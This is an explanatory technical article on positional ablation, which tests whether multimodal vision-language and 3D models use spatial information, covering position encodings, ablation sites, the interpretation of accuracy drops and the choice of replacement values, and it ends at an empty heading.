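# Positional ablation: testing whether multimodal models use the geometry they are given

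## How geometry enters a multimodal model and what removing it can show

A positional ablation tests whether a machine-learning model uses the spatial information it receives, such as where each piece of an image lies, how far away a wall is, or where the camera stood. The experimenter removes or scrambles that information, leaves the rest of the input unchanged, and measures how much performance changes. A drop in performance suggests that the model was using the geometry, and no change suggests that it was not. Either interpretation can be wrong, so much of the method consists of controls for other explanations.

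Multimodal models take in pictures, video or 3D measurements as well as text. Many developers add geometry to these models so that they can answer questions about the layout of a room or steer a robot. If a model then scores better on a benchmark, the score alone is not enough to determine whether the geometry caused the improvement, because the new model has usually also had extra training on spatial questions.

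### From pictures to tokens

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. A token can stand for a piece of text, a patch of an image or a geometric measurement. Its embedding is the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. The model looks up text embeddings in a table, but image embeddings take more steps to produce.

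The first part of that machinery is a vision encoder, usually a descendant of the Vision Transformer that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which gives HW/P² patches, or 196 for a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches. A learned matrix turns the pixel values of each patch into an embedding, and a stack of layers then exchanges information between patches. A projector, typically a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one or two layers, converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model. The language model then handles them like the embeddings of any other tokens, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for Qwen 2.5 VL, a widely used open model, and attends to image and text together while it writes its answer.

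Some newer models feed image features into the language model at several points. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a design that takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. Altering only the input sequence therefore leaves part of the image signal unchanged.

### Why attention needs positions

Tokens exchange information through self-attention. Each token produces a query, a key and a value vector. To update a token, the model takes the dot product of its query with every token's key, divides each result by the square root of the number of dimensions in a key, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. This calculation doesn't use the tokens' positions, so rearranging the patches of a photograph would leave each patch's weighted sum unchanged.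 *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) describes a transformer without position information as "entirely invariant to sequence ordering".

The remedy is a position encoding, a signal that gives the transformer each token's location in a sequence, image or scene. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, added a vector of sines and cosines to each embedding, and its experiments with learned vectors gave nearly identical results. Dosovitskiy's Vision Transformer learns one vector for each patch position and adds it to the patch embedding. These vectors contain no information about rows and columns at the start of training, so the model has to learn from data that patch 15 lies directly above patch 29 in a grid 14 patches wide.

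Most current language models use rotary encoding instead, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. It adds nothing to the embedding. It groups the dimensions of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the notation of Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding*, a pair (x, y) at position m, with rotation speed θ, becomes:

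x′ = x cos(mθ) − y sin(mθ)

y′ = x sin(mθ) + y cos(mθ)

The useful property appears in the dot product. Suppose the query pair has length |q| and points at angle α, and the key pair has length |k| and points at angle β. After rotation the query at position m points at α + mθ and the key at position n points at β + nθ, so their dot product is

|q| |k| cos(β − α + (n − m)θ).

The absolute positions cancel, leaving only the distance n − m, and the vectors keep their lengths. Each pair of dimensions turns at a different speed. In a common setting with 128 dimensions, the fastest pair turns by one radian per position and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of that, so the fast pairs can distinguish neighbouring tokens and the slow ones can distinguish tokens thousands of positions apart.

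A learned position vector becomes part of the token, so later layers can copy it anywhere, whereas rotary encoding acts only on queries and keys and leaves the values alone. Giving all image tokens the same rotary position therefore removes the rotation between them without changing their content. The model still has other sources of order information. A language model's causal mask, which lets each token attend only to earlier ones, makes early and late tokens behave differently even without position encoding. In the Qwen3.5 models that underlie *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), three of every four layers use linear attention, which also depends on order because it updates a running summary token by token.

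An image also has two dimensions where a sentence has one. A language model with plain rotary encoding numbers the patches row by row, so in a grid 24 patches wide, a patch is one step from its right-hand neighbour but 24 steps from the patch directly below it. *C²RoPE* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this spatial locality loss. The usual solution is multimodal rotary encoding. As *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) formulates it, each token has three indices, for time, height and width, and each index rotates its own share of the query and key dimensions. For text tokens, all three indices are the same.

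### Adding the third dimension

A patch's row and column give its position in the picture but not in the room. A geometry channel is any input route that carries spatial information, and developers have built several for 3D scenes.

One is to compute a 3D coordinate for each patch and add it to the patch's features. Video-3D LLM, by Zheng, Huang and Wang (2024), starts from video with a depth value at every pixel. The camera's optical parameters turn a pixel into a viewing ray, the depth fixes a point on that ray, and the camera's recorded pose places the point in the coordinates of the room. The model averages these points over each patch, encodes the average with sines and cosines, and sums:

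e_vis = e_img + e_coord

LLaVA-3D, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), also adds encoded coordinates to the patch features, but it encodes them with a small trainable two-layer network. Its paper describes the addition as happening after the projector, while Ye and colleagues, who use LLaVA-3D as their baseline, place it before, so it is worth checking the code before removing the term. Both models also receive coordinates in other ways. When the task is to describe an object at a given location, Video-3D LLM adds the encoded centre of the object's box to a special token in the prompt, and LLaVA-3D takes a separate coordinate token. Zeroing the patch coordinates does not remove these inputs.

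Depth sensors are not always available, and a newer family of models does without them. A pretrained reconstruction model, which estimates 3D structure from ordinary video, supplies geometry features F_G, and a fusion step combines them with the visual features F_V. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, write the simplest version as

F = F_V + MLP(F_G),

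with a resizing step where the two grids differ. Other models append geometry tokens to the sequence, F = [F_V, MLP(Z_G)], where Z_G is a compact set of geometry features that the model has selected with the help of the question. Zhang and colleagues found that models often leave such fused geometry largely unused. That is less odd than it sounds. The reconstruction model worked from the same frames as the vision encoder, so its features contain nothing about this particular scene that was not already in the pixels. They can only make it easier to extract.

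Point clouds, sets of measured 3D points, can also enter the model directly. SpatialLM passes them through a point-cloud encoder and a projector and feeds the resulting tokens to the language model, which by default numbers them in sequence, like words. *SoPE* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces that number with a sequence index, a distance and two angles, which puts the 3D position into the rotary encoding itself. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) sums image features, point-cloud features and encoded coordinates in every token, and the language model still applies its own sequence positions. Spatial information is redundant when it arrives by more than one route. At least three signals in Pts3D-LLM carry information about position, so ablating one of them tests only that signal.

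### Four different claims

A developer who writes that a model "understands 3D space" may mean any of four things.

- Geometry is present in the input. Reading the code settles this.
- Geometry is decodable from the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. The usual test is a probe, a small separate model that someone trains to predict, say, depth from those numbers.
- Geometry affects the answer: change it, keep everything else fixed, and the model replies differently.
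- Geometry improves the answer: the model is right more often with it than without it.

None of the first three guarantees the next. The early layers can discard a channel that is present. A probe can recover depth to the centimetre from activations that no later layer uses, because its success depends only on what the activations contain. Geometry can also change answers without improving them. Suppose scrambling the coordinates changes 60 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 60 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but at least 120 answers depended on the coordinates.

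A positional ablation bears on the last two claims. If the experimenter records only accuracy, it bears on the last one alone.

### The drop and the headroom

The basic measure is a subtraction:

drop = accuracy before − accuracy after

A drop in accuracy after an ablation is hard to interpret without knowing how far accuracy could have fallen. Headroom is accuracy before the ablation minus chance level, and it is the most that an ablation can remove by destroying information. A model that scores 31% on four-option questions has six points of headroom, since guessing would score 25%. If scrambling its geometry lowers accuracy by one point, we learn little about whether the model uses that geometry.

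How large an ablation's effect appears depends on what the drop in accuracy is divided by. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) tested LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about photographs, on a standard dataset called VQAv2. Replacing each question's photograph with a random other one lowered accuracy from 68.97% to 36.46%, a drop of 32.51 points. Always giving the most common answer scores 31.42%, so LXMERT had 37.55 points of headroom above that floor, and the wrong photographs removed 87% of it. The paper divides the drop either by the distance from the floor to a perfect score or by the model's own accuracy, and both give about 47%. Only the share of headroom measures how close the model came to losing its whole advantage over the floor.

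The reverse test paired the right photograph with a different question chosen at random. Accuracy was 27.41%, four points below the floor, probably because LXMERT answered the question it received and replied "no" where the answer key had a number. Lost information cannot explain a score below the floor, since a model with no usable question could still have given the most common answer.

A score far below chance is a warning sign in a positional ablation. On a four-option test with the correct letters spread evenly, a model that has lost all the relevant information and guesses will score about 25%, and so will a model that always writes "B". A score of 8% over several hundred questions needs another cause. Most often, the model is repeating fragments or writing text in which the scoring script finds no option letter. The ablation has then damaged the model's ability to answer at all, so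 the size of the drop doesn't measure its use of geometry. The other possible cause is that the substitute is real geometry attached to the wrong objects, so a model that follows it is systematically wrong. Reading a few dozen of the replies is usually enough to tell which has happened.

### Where the test comes from

The procedure predates both multimodal models and transformers. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) used it to measure which variables mattered to a classifier made of many decision trees. After building each tree, he randomly permuted the values of one variable among the examples the tree had not trained on, then ran those examples through the tree again. The rise in errors was his measure of the variable's importance. On the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, permuting the votes on a single issue tripled the error in predicting party.

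Breiman found that a variable can be important to a finished model yet add little when a new one is built. In a diabetes dataset, variable 8 ranked second in importance, but adding it to a forest built on variable 2 alone reduced the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two variables carried some of the same information. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) later named the two quantities. Model reliance is what permutation measures in any finished predictor, and algorithm reliance is the difference between fitting with the variable and fitting again without it. In work on neural networks, they correspond to test-time ablation, which alters the input of a finished model, and training-time ablation, which trains a second model for comparison. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) treats the absence of any refitting as the main fault of Breiman's measure. That criticism is fair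 if the aim is to learn which variables matter in the world, but the finished model is the right one to test if the aim is to learn what that particular model does.

Gat and colleagues extended permutation from single variables to whole modalities, such as all of the image or all of the question, again after training. They reported that newer, more accurate models tended to rely less on the picture than their predecessors, but their tables only partly support this. On VQA-CP, a version of the dataset rearranged so that habitual answers are correct less often, the most accurate model lost 21 points when given the wrong images and a weaker one lost 25. On VQAv2, the most accurate model lost the most.

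A year later, *SHAPE* (2022) raised the main objection to the method. It argues that because a permuted dataset pairs inputs that never occurred together, the score partly measures how strongly the modalities were correlated to begin with. This problem is especially serious for geometry. Swapping the depth maps of two rooms may give a sofa the shape of a staircase. The drop in performance then reflects both the loss of information and the fact that the input is unlike any the model saw in training.

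Papers on multimodal models now run versions of this test under several names, including token permutation, token replacement (as in the Token Replacement Test), geometry intervention and knockout. Others run it without naming it. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, compares original and "neutral" image coordinates, chosen separately for attention between text and image and for attention within the image, which gives four configurations. The same terms can also mean something else. In *Pts3D-LLM*, "token permutations" are candidate orders for feeding points to the model, which is a design choice rather than a test of what the model uses.

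## Choosing where to remove position: encoder, token order or language model

An image-language model receives information about a patch's location at three points. The vision encoder attaches a position to each patch, the projected vectors reach the language model in a particular order, and the language model assigns them positions again. An experimenter can disrupt any of these, and the choice can determine whether accuracy falls or rises. In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on naming the spatial relation between two objects in a photograph. Accuracy was 87% with positions intact, fell to 9% when they were removed from the encoder, and rose to 91% when they were removed from the image tokens inside the language model.

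### The three sites

The earliest place to remove position is the encoder's position encoding. If the encoder uses learned position vectors, the experimenter zeroes or permutes those vectors before the encoder adds them to the patches. If it uses rotary encoding, the experimenter changes the row and column numbers that set the rotation angles. Every later stage then works with features that the encoder computed without correct positions.

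To remove position from the token order, the experimenter runs the encoder and projector normally, then permutes the finished vectors just before they enter the language model. Each vector keeps its contents, and only its place in the sequence changes. For images, the original order reflects where each patch sits, because developers feed patches in row by row. A set of 3D points has no natural reading order, so *Pts3D-LLM* had to choose among candidate orders.

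The last place to remove position is the language model's position indices, from which it computes its rotary angles. *Circle-RoPE* (2025) distinguishes three existing ways to number image tokens: by their place in the flattened sequence, by their row and column, or with one shared index for the whole image. An experimenter who gives all image tokens the same index is therefore switching the model to a scheme that some developers use on purpose. In a model that already uses a shared index, shuffling the indices among the image tokens changes nothing.

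The last two sites are easy to confuse in code. A language model with plain rotary encoding numbers tokens in order of arrival, so shuffling the tokens also changes which index each one gets. With row-and-column indices, the outcome depends on whether the indices stay with the slots or move with the tokens. If they move with the tokens, the rotation between any two image tokens stays the same, and the shuffle changes only which tokens come earlier in the sequence.

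### What a permutation changes

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis*, work out the algebra for microscope slides. Software cuts each slide into patches, and a predictor combines the patch features into one diagnosis. Let the rows of a matrix H hold the patch features and the rows of E hold the position encodings that the predictor adds to them. A permutation matrix Π reorders rows, and its transpose Πᵀ restores the original order. If F is any function whose output does not depend on the order of the rows, then

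F(ΠH + E) = F(H + ΠᵀE).

The proof takes one line. Since ΠΠᵀ is the identity, ΠH + E equals Π(H + ΠᵀE), and F is unaffected by the Π in front. Moving the features among fixed positions is thus the same intervention as moving the positions, in the opposite direction, among fixed features. Moving both together does nothing at all:

F(ΠH + ΠE) = F(Π(H + E)) = F(H + E).

Suppose three patches have features 2, 4 and 9, each a single number, and position encodings 10, 20 and 30. If Π moves the last feature to the front, the features become 9, 2, 4.

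| What moves | Inputs to F | Largest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 24, 39 | 39 | 25 |
| Features | 19, 22, 34 | 34 | 25 |
| Encodings, in the opposite direction | 22, 34, 19 | 34 | 25 |
| Features and encodings together | 39, 12, 24 | 39 | 25 |

The middle two rows contain the same three numbers, as the first equation requires, and the last row contains the original three. A function that returns the largest input changes its output when features are paired with different encodings, but the mean stays at 25 throughout. The mean is Li and colleagues' counterexample to the idea that adding position encodings makes a model sensitive to position. If F averages its inputs, the encodings contribute a constant, and no reassignment can change the output. A real network usually has nonlinear layers before any averaging, so it can be sensitive to reassignment, but this is not guaranteed.

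They also describe a null result with a more mundane cause. Some slide models arrange the patches on a padded grid and take positions from the grid, without reading the physical coordinates. Permuting the coordinates in the data file then leaves the model's input unchanged, so the test would come back null whatever weights the model had learned.

For models that do use coordinates, the experimenter has to rebuild whatever the software derived from them, such as a graph linking each patch to its nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues did this on PANDA, a set of 10,616 slides for grading prostate cancer, keeping the patch features fixed and permuting all the coordinates. They measured AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of cases and 0.5 for a random one. AUC fell by 0.0073 for 2DMambaMIL, by 0.0147 for the graph network PatchGCN, and by 0.0374 for their own model, ResTopoMIL. The predicted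 label changed on 1.8%, 3.2% and 7.8% of slides, respectively. ResTopoMIL's larger response is partly by design, because its training penalised it for representing intact slides and slides with reassigned coordinates too similarly. The small drops for the other two models still measure the effect of a real change in their inputs, unlike the padded-grid null result.

### Order without position encodings

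The equations above assume that F ignores row order. This is true of a bidirectional encoder followed by pooling, but not of a language model, because its causal mask makes the output depend on row order.

A small example shows how the mask makes a token's value depend on order. Suppose three image tokens have the values 2, 4 and 9, there is no position encoding, and each layer replaces a token's value with the plain average of its own value and those before it. After one layer the values are 2, 3 and 5. If the tokens arrive in reverse order, the first layer gives 9, 6.5 and 5. The final token has the value 5 either way, because it averages the same three numbers. In the second layer, the final token averages 2, 3 and 5 to get 3.33 in the original order, and 9, 6.5 and 5 to get 6.83 in the reverse order. Its value now depends on the order, even without position encoding, because the earlier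 tokens averaged different sets of numbers in the first layer.

Giving every image token the same index removes the rotary signal among them but leaves the tokens in row-by-row order. The model could still infer a token's rough location, in any of its dozens of layers, from how many tokens came before it. Shuffling the tokens while keeping the indices in their slots breaks the link between a token's location and both its index and that count. An experimenter who wants to remove order from the language model should therefore shuffle the tokens and treat equalised indices as a weaker intervention.

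### Position inside the patch features

Neither of those interventions changes the information the encoder has already added to each vector. Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, examined that information in 14 vision transformers with no language model attached. In one experiment, they cut two overlapping crops from the same image. The pixels in the overlap are identical, but each patch there has a different position in the two crops' grids of rows and columns. They compared the two vectors for each shared patch by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction.

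For CLIP, the encoder family used in LLaVA-1.5, the similarity was about 0.67 whether the crops differed by one, two or three steps. When Shi and colleagues changed the indices so that each shared patch had the same position in both crops, the similarity rose to between 0.87 and 0.92. For DINOv3, an encoder with rotary encoding, it rose from 0.66 to 0.96 at the largest offset. Shi and colleagues attribute the whole original loss to mismatched positions because the pixels are the same. This slightly overstates the effect of position, since each patch vector also contains information from parts of its crop that the other crop lacks. They also write that realignment restored similarity in every model, but for the encoder SigLIP2 it fell from 0.69 to 0.63 at an offset of two and from 0.69 to 0.62 at an offset of three. The CLIP results still clearly show that a good part of each patch vector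 depends on the position assigned to the patch.

In their other main experiment, they used 370 stereo pairs (left and right views of the same scene) and matched tokens between the views by similarity. They measured the average distance in pixels between the predicted and true matches.

| Encoder positions | CLIP (learned vectors) | DINOv3 (rotary) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Zeroed | 53.8 | 51.9 |
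| Shuffled separately in each view | 66.8 | 60.5 |
| Shuffled the same way in both views | 19.2 | 60.4 |

Wrong positions did not harm CLIP's performance as long as they were the same in both views. Shi and colleagues conclude that, for encoders with learned position vectors, consistency matters more than spatial correctness. A simpler reading is that the vectors help match tokens by marking which ones share a grid cell. Most matching points in this dataset shift by less than one patch between the views, so the correct match usually occupies the same cell. Two tokens with the same position vector are therefore probably a match, whichever vector it is. Rotary encoding adds no such vector to the token, which would explain why applying the same shuffle to both views didn't restore DINOv3's performance. The experiment is good evidence that learned positions persist in the features, but weaker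 evidence that the features represent geometry.

A language model can use spatial information that the encoder has left in the image tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* finds that the vision encoder is the main source of spatial information and that the language model's own representation of spatial relations is secondary. It also finds that this information is spread over many image tokens, including background ones. Removing or swapping the tokens of the two objects in a question may therefore leave much of the information about their arrangement in place.

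### Shuffling LLaVA's image tokens

The best-known test of token order is consistent with this explanation, though the paper that reported it drew a different conclusion. The test used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which represents an image with 576 tokens and uses plain rotary encoding in its language model. Randomly permuting the image tokens after the projector barely changed accuracy.

| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled | Change |
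|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions about photographs) | 78.2 | 77.35 | −0.85 |
| POPE (is a named object present?) | 87.3 | 87.10 | −0.2 |
| GQA (questions about objects and their relations) | 61.36 | 58.62 | −2.74 |
| CV-Bench 2D (counting and spatial relations) | 56.59 | 56.26 | −0.33 |

They described the model as treating an image as a "bag of tokens", by analogy with text models that ignore word order. The table supports this description if it means only that LLaVA hardly needs the order of its image tokens on these benchmarks. The shuffle scrambled both the rotary indices and the order that the causal mask reveals. But it came after the encoder, so each vector kept its traces of its original location, and the shuffled sequence still contained information about the image's layout.

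The benchmarks are also part of the explanation. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, which seldom depends on how the image is arranged. The same researchers retrained LLaVA with progressively fewer image tokens by averaging neighbouring ones, down to a single token for the whole image. The largest drop in performance on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D was 8.5%. They acknowledged that this might reflect the benchmarks as much as the model. A single token has no order, so such a small drop means that these questions can mostly be answered without token order, which leaves little for a shuffling test to detect.

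Their own explanation concerned the length, or norm, of the vectors. Image vectors entering LLaVA's language model had norms between about 10 and 1,000, while text vectors had norms between about 0.3 and 1. The argument runs as follows. An attention score is |q||k| cos φ/√d, where φ is the angle between query and key and includes the rotary rotation. Very long image vectors would produce huge scores and swamp the text, so during training the model learns to scale its attention to images down. Write α for the resulting attention weight on an image token j. The effect of the angle on that weight is

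∂α/∂φ = α(∂sⱼ/∂φ − Σₖ αₖ ∂sₖ/∂φ),

where the s are the attention scores. Everything on the right is multiplied by α, so a token that receives little attention also has little positional sensitivity.

The calculus is right, but the argument starts from the doubtful assumption that a longer embedding gives a proportionally longer query and key. LLaVA's language model rescales each vector to a standard size before computing queries and keys, which cancels most of the difference. Norms can still matter because each layer adds its output to the existing vector, and an addition of ordinary size changes the direction of a very long vector less than that of a short one. That would slow down all processing of image tokens, not specifically the processing of position.

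The researchers retrained the model with two versions of the repair. The first rescaled the image vectors to match the text, and the second also added features from intermediate layers of the encoder. On their synthetic test of 3,000 questions about the arrangement of coloured shapes, accuracy rose from 56.63% to 59.30% with rescaling and to 64.80% with both changes. On CV-Bench 2D, it rose from 56.59% to 59.91% with rescaling and to 58.69% with both. These gains are real, but they don't establish that the model made better use of image positions. Li et al. (2026), in *The Unseen Bias*, corrected the same mismatch in LLaVA-1.5 and also found improvements on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Better use of image positions cannot explain those improvements, because MMLU has no images.

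The first version of the LLaVA work also lacked the most direct check, shuffling the repaired model's tokens to see whether order now mattered more. The revised version adds three measurements: an index of reliance on token order, a measure of how attention heads divide between image and text, and a probe of sensitivity to rotary encoding. It reports that the repairs restore positional sensitivity. The first version had attributed the weak positional signal to low attention to image tokens, but the revised version reports that image tokens and system prompts dominate attention. The finding that shuffling lowers performance only slightly doesn't depend on either account.

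### Encoder against language model in one network

LLaVA's small losses are easier to interpret alongside results from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where Zhang and colleagues altered position encoding in both the encoder and the language model. Qwen's encoder uses rotary encoding by row and column, and its language model uses it by time, height and width. The researchers used What'sUp, the test of spatial relations from the start of this section, and VG Attribution, a non-spatial control which has questions about the attributes of objects. They also built MulSeT, a benchmark of four-option questions about two views of a simulated room. In its Distance Comparison task, the model has to find the object closest to a given one.

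| Positions altered in Qwen2.5-VL-7B | What'sUp | VG Attribution | Distance Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.65 | 90.79 | 43.41 |
| Encoder rows and columns, zeroed | 8.99 | 85.85 | 26.35 |
| Language model x and y, shuffled, image tokens only | 89.48 | 90.62 | 43.14 |
| Language model x and y, shuffled, image and text | 80.79 | 90.61 | 38.84 |
| All language model indices, shuffled, image and text | 2.92 | 1.63 | 0.85 |

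The caption of the paper's main results needs correcting before anyone reuses these figures. It states that unstarred rows alter only text tokens, but they must alter only image tokens. The encoder rows are unstarred, and the encoder processes no text. The body of the paper also describes one group of unstarred rows as resetting the positions of visual tokens. In an unstarred row that zeroes every language-model index, What'sUp accuracy is 90.52%, which is hardly possible if all the words in the question had lost their positions. When the zeroing certainly included text, accuracy was below 1%.

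The other label concerns the encoder. In the main results, the figures for shuffling are 8.99% on What'sUp and a loss of 4.94 points on VG Attribution. Two appendix tables label this experiment "zeroing", and one of them lists shuffling separately, with 9.7% and a loss of 7.98 points. The conclusion is the same under either label.

The correction matters more for the language model. Shuffling its x and y indices lowered What'sUp accuracy by 5.86 points when the shuffle included text tokens, but raised it by 2.83 points when only image tokens were shuffled. Text tokens have x and y indices too, so at least some of the 5.86-point drop may have occurred because the model processed the question less well. The question remained readable because the time index still kept the words in order. When the time index was shuffled too, accuracy fell to about 2% even on the non-spatial control, so the damage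 was not limited to spatial reasoning.

Removing position from the encoder lowers accuracy to 8.99%, which is too large a drop for lost information alone to explain. The photographs in each half of What'sUp divide about equally among four relations, so guessing would score about 25%. General damage to the model doesn't fully explain the drop either, because the model still scores 85.85% on VG Attribution. Only the replies could show whether the model named systematically wrong relations or answered in a form the scoring didn't accept.

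LLaVA-OneVision, a newer relative of LLaVA that Zhang and colleagues also tested, gives cleaner evidence. It normally gets almost 99% of What'sUp right. When they shuffled only the horizontal positions in its encoder, accuracy fell to 49% on "left" and 48% on "right" but stayed at 92% on "on" and 84% on "under". That is roughly what we'd expect from a model that can still tell that two objects are side by side but has to guess which is on the left. When they shuffled only the vertical positions, accuracy in the other half of the test stayed at 95% on "left" and "right" but fell to 44% on "front" and 40% on "behind", presumably because more distant objects tend to appear higher in a photograph. A general disturbance of the encoder would not produce this selective pattern.

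In Qwen, the separation was less clear than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Zeroing the horizontal positions nearly eliminated correct answers for "left" and "right", but it also reduced accuracy for "on" from 100% to 36%.

The language model's positions sometimes matter. In LLaVA-OneVision, shuffling them among the image tokens lowered accuracy by less than one point on What'sUp but by 14 points on COCO-QA, which asks about spatial relations in ordinary, more cluttered photographs. In Mono-InternVL-2B, which does much of its visual processing in the language model, the same shuffling lowered accuracy on What'sUp by 28 points, compared with 15 for shuffling the encoder's positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model rely more on the encoder's positions, but for Mono-InternVL the COCO-QA results support this by less than two points and the What'sUp results contradict it.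 The model's accuracy on What'sUp was only 37% to begin with and fell below 25% after either intervention, so neither drop is strong evidence.

Azimuth Transfer, the most difficult MulSeT task, asks for the direction of an object as seen from another viewpoint. People got 51% right and Qwen got 27.25%, only 2.25 points above chance, so the task can show almost no loss when positions are removed. Nearly every intervention raised Qwen's score, and zeroing the encoder's positions raised it by 7.31 points. A shift in which options the model favours is a more plausible explanation than better spatial reasoning without positions. On Distance Comparison, Qwen started 18.41 points above chance. Zeroing the encoder's positions removed 17.06 of those points, while shuffling x and y among the image tokens in the language model removed 0.27.

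### What a null result at one site permits

If shuffling image tokens leaves accuracy unchanged, the language model did not need their order to answer those questions, given the features it received. The shuffling results for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL support roughly this conclusion. They don't show that the model ignores where things are, and the encoder results for Qwen contradict that broader claim.

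A null result at the encoder would be stronger evidence than one at the other two sites, because the encoder comes first, but some encoders have layout built into their structure. Swin Transformer processes patches in local windows and then merges neighbours, so its computation depends on which patches are adjacent even without a position signal. When Shi and colleagues zeroed that signal, the matching error rose only from 30.9 to 34.9 pixels, a far smaller increase than for most of the other encoders. In a 3D model, depth values or room coordinates may also enter after the encoder, and an encoder ablation doesn't remove them.

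A null result in overall accuracy can also hide a strong effect on the model's answers. Zeroing the language model's indices for Qwen's image tokens raised What'sUp accuracy by less than four points overall, but from 44% to 74% on photographs where the right answer was "left". Qwen's language model had been using those indices, and they had been lowering its accuracy. *From Bias to Balance* (2025) reports a related problem. It moved the same visual content to different places in an image and found that models often gave inconsistent answers. It traced the cause to the language model's position encoding, since the encoder recognised the content reliably wherever it was. Such results give developers a reason to change the position encoding, but they also show that the model uses it.

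An experimenter can conclude that a model doesn't use image position at all only if disabling the encoder's positions, the token order and the language model's position indices together causes no change on questions that require location. Removing them one at a time can give three null results even in a model that depends heavily on position, if each route can substitute for the others.

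## Choosing what to put in place of the geometry

Deleting the geometry tokens would shorten the sequence and shift every later token, so most experimenters keep the tokens and overwrite their values. The choice of new values can determine the result, because some values preserve some of the geometric information and others disrupt the model in ways unrelated to geometry.

The choice also depends on which alternative explanation the experimenter wants to rule out. Adding geometry tokens can raise accuracy even if the model never uses the geometry. Extra tokens give a transformer more positions to compute at before it answers, and a block of tokens that always appears in the same place can cue the format of the answer. Learning to predict depth during training may also improve the model's other weights, so that it no longer needs the depth tokens afterward.

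### Eight substitutes

Five of the substitutes below belong to the Token Replacement Test, which Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna introduced in *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026). The other three are constants, shuffling and swapping.

| Substitute | Destroys | Preserves | Tests whether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | All content and the usual scale | Number and place of tokens | The tokens' presence is enough |
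| Constant or mean | All variation | Number, place, rough scale | A fixed cue is enough |
| Plain noise | All content and the usual scale | Number, place, variety | Any varied filler will do |
| Distribution-matched noise | All content | Number, place, mean and spread | Plain noise did harm through its scale |
| Shuffling within an example | The link between value and token or view | Every value from the scene | The model uses that link |
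| Swapping between examples | The link between geometry and scene | Realistic, coherent geometry | Any real geometry will do |
| First token repeated | Differences between tokens | Content of the first token | Extra tokens help without extra content |
| True geometry | The model's own errors | Number and place of tokens | Better geometry would help |

Replacing geometry with zeros may not remove it, because a zero often has a meaning. A room coordinate of (0, 0, 0) is the origin of the room's coordinates, and a depth of zero puts a surface against the lens. The effect also depends on when the experimenter inserts the zeros. In Video-3D LLM, zeroing a coordinate before the sine and cosine encoding gives sin 0 = 0 and cos 0 = 1, the valid code for the origin. Zeroing the code after encoding gives a vector that no coordinate can produce, because sin² + cos² = 1 for every pair.

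A zero vector also affects the computation inside a language model. LLaVA's language model computes queries and keys without adding constants, so a zero embedding produces a zero query. Its attention score with every earlier token is then 0, so the first layer weights all the tokens up to that point equally and adds the average of their values to the zero embedding.

One way around this is to replace the geometry with a learned vector that marks it as missing. *GeoReader* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds camera geometry to a learned vector at each geometry token, and uses that vector alone when a signal is missing. Its "zero" test restores this vector instead of writing zeros. The idea is sound, but the tested model was trained only on questions with several views and may never have been trained on the vector alone.

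Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, checked whether zeros are unusually harmful. Their method reduces hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5 by comparing the model's predictions with and without the image. On a benchmark that grades the answers, it scored 3.55 when zeros replaced the image features, 3.48 with a "no image" vector learned from 100 images, 3.22 with shuffled image tokens and 3.15 with noise. They concluded that zeros are not uniquely pathological. This is weak evidence that zeros are harmless in a positional ablation, because the score measures how well each substitute suppresses hallucinations, and the learned vector may be as unfamiliar to the model as zeros are.

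A constant or a mean keeps the scale realistic if the experimenter averages the coordinates before encoding them, which gives a valid position near the middle of the room. If the experimenter averages the codes instead, the sines and cosines of widely spread angles cancel and the result shrinks towards zero.

Plain noise usually means independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A vector of d such numbers has a length of about √d, which is 64 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model. That model's text embeddings are no longer than about 1, so plain noise can be 60 or more times too long. Distribution-matched noise corrects this. Zhang and colleagues used it to replace the general-purpose latent tokens of a model called Mull-Tokens, giving each noise vector the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the original vector. Matched noise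 has about the right length, but it is still unlike a real embedding because its direction is almost random. If the mean is close to zero, its cosine similarity to the original will typically be within a few hundredths of zero in a space of several thousand dimensions.

Repeating the first token removes the differences between tokens but keeps the first token's content. In the version of Qwen that Zhang and colleagues tested, four vectors in a two-by-two grid represent a depth map, so the model receives the top-left vector four times. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model didn't need the other three vectors, but it may still be using the top-left one.

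Unlike the other substitutes, injecting the true geometry should improve accuracy. If accuracy rises, the model can use geometry and its own estimates were limiting its performance. If accuracy stays the same, either the model ignores the tokens or its estimates were already good enough for the questions.

### Permutations that leave geometry in place

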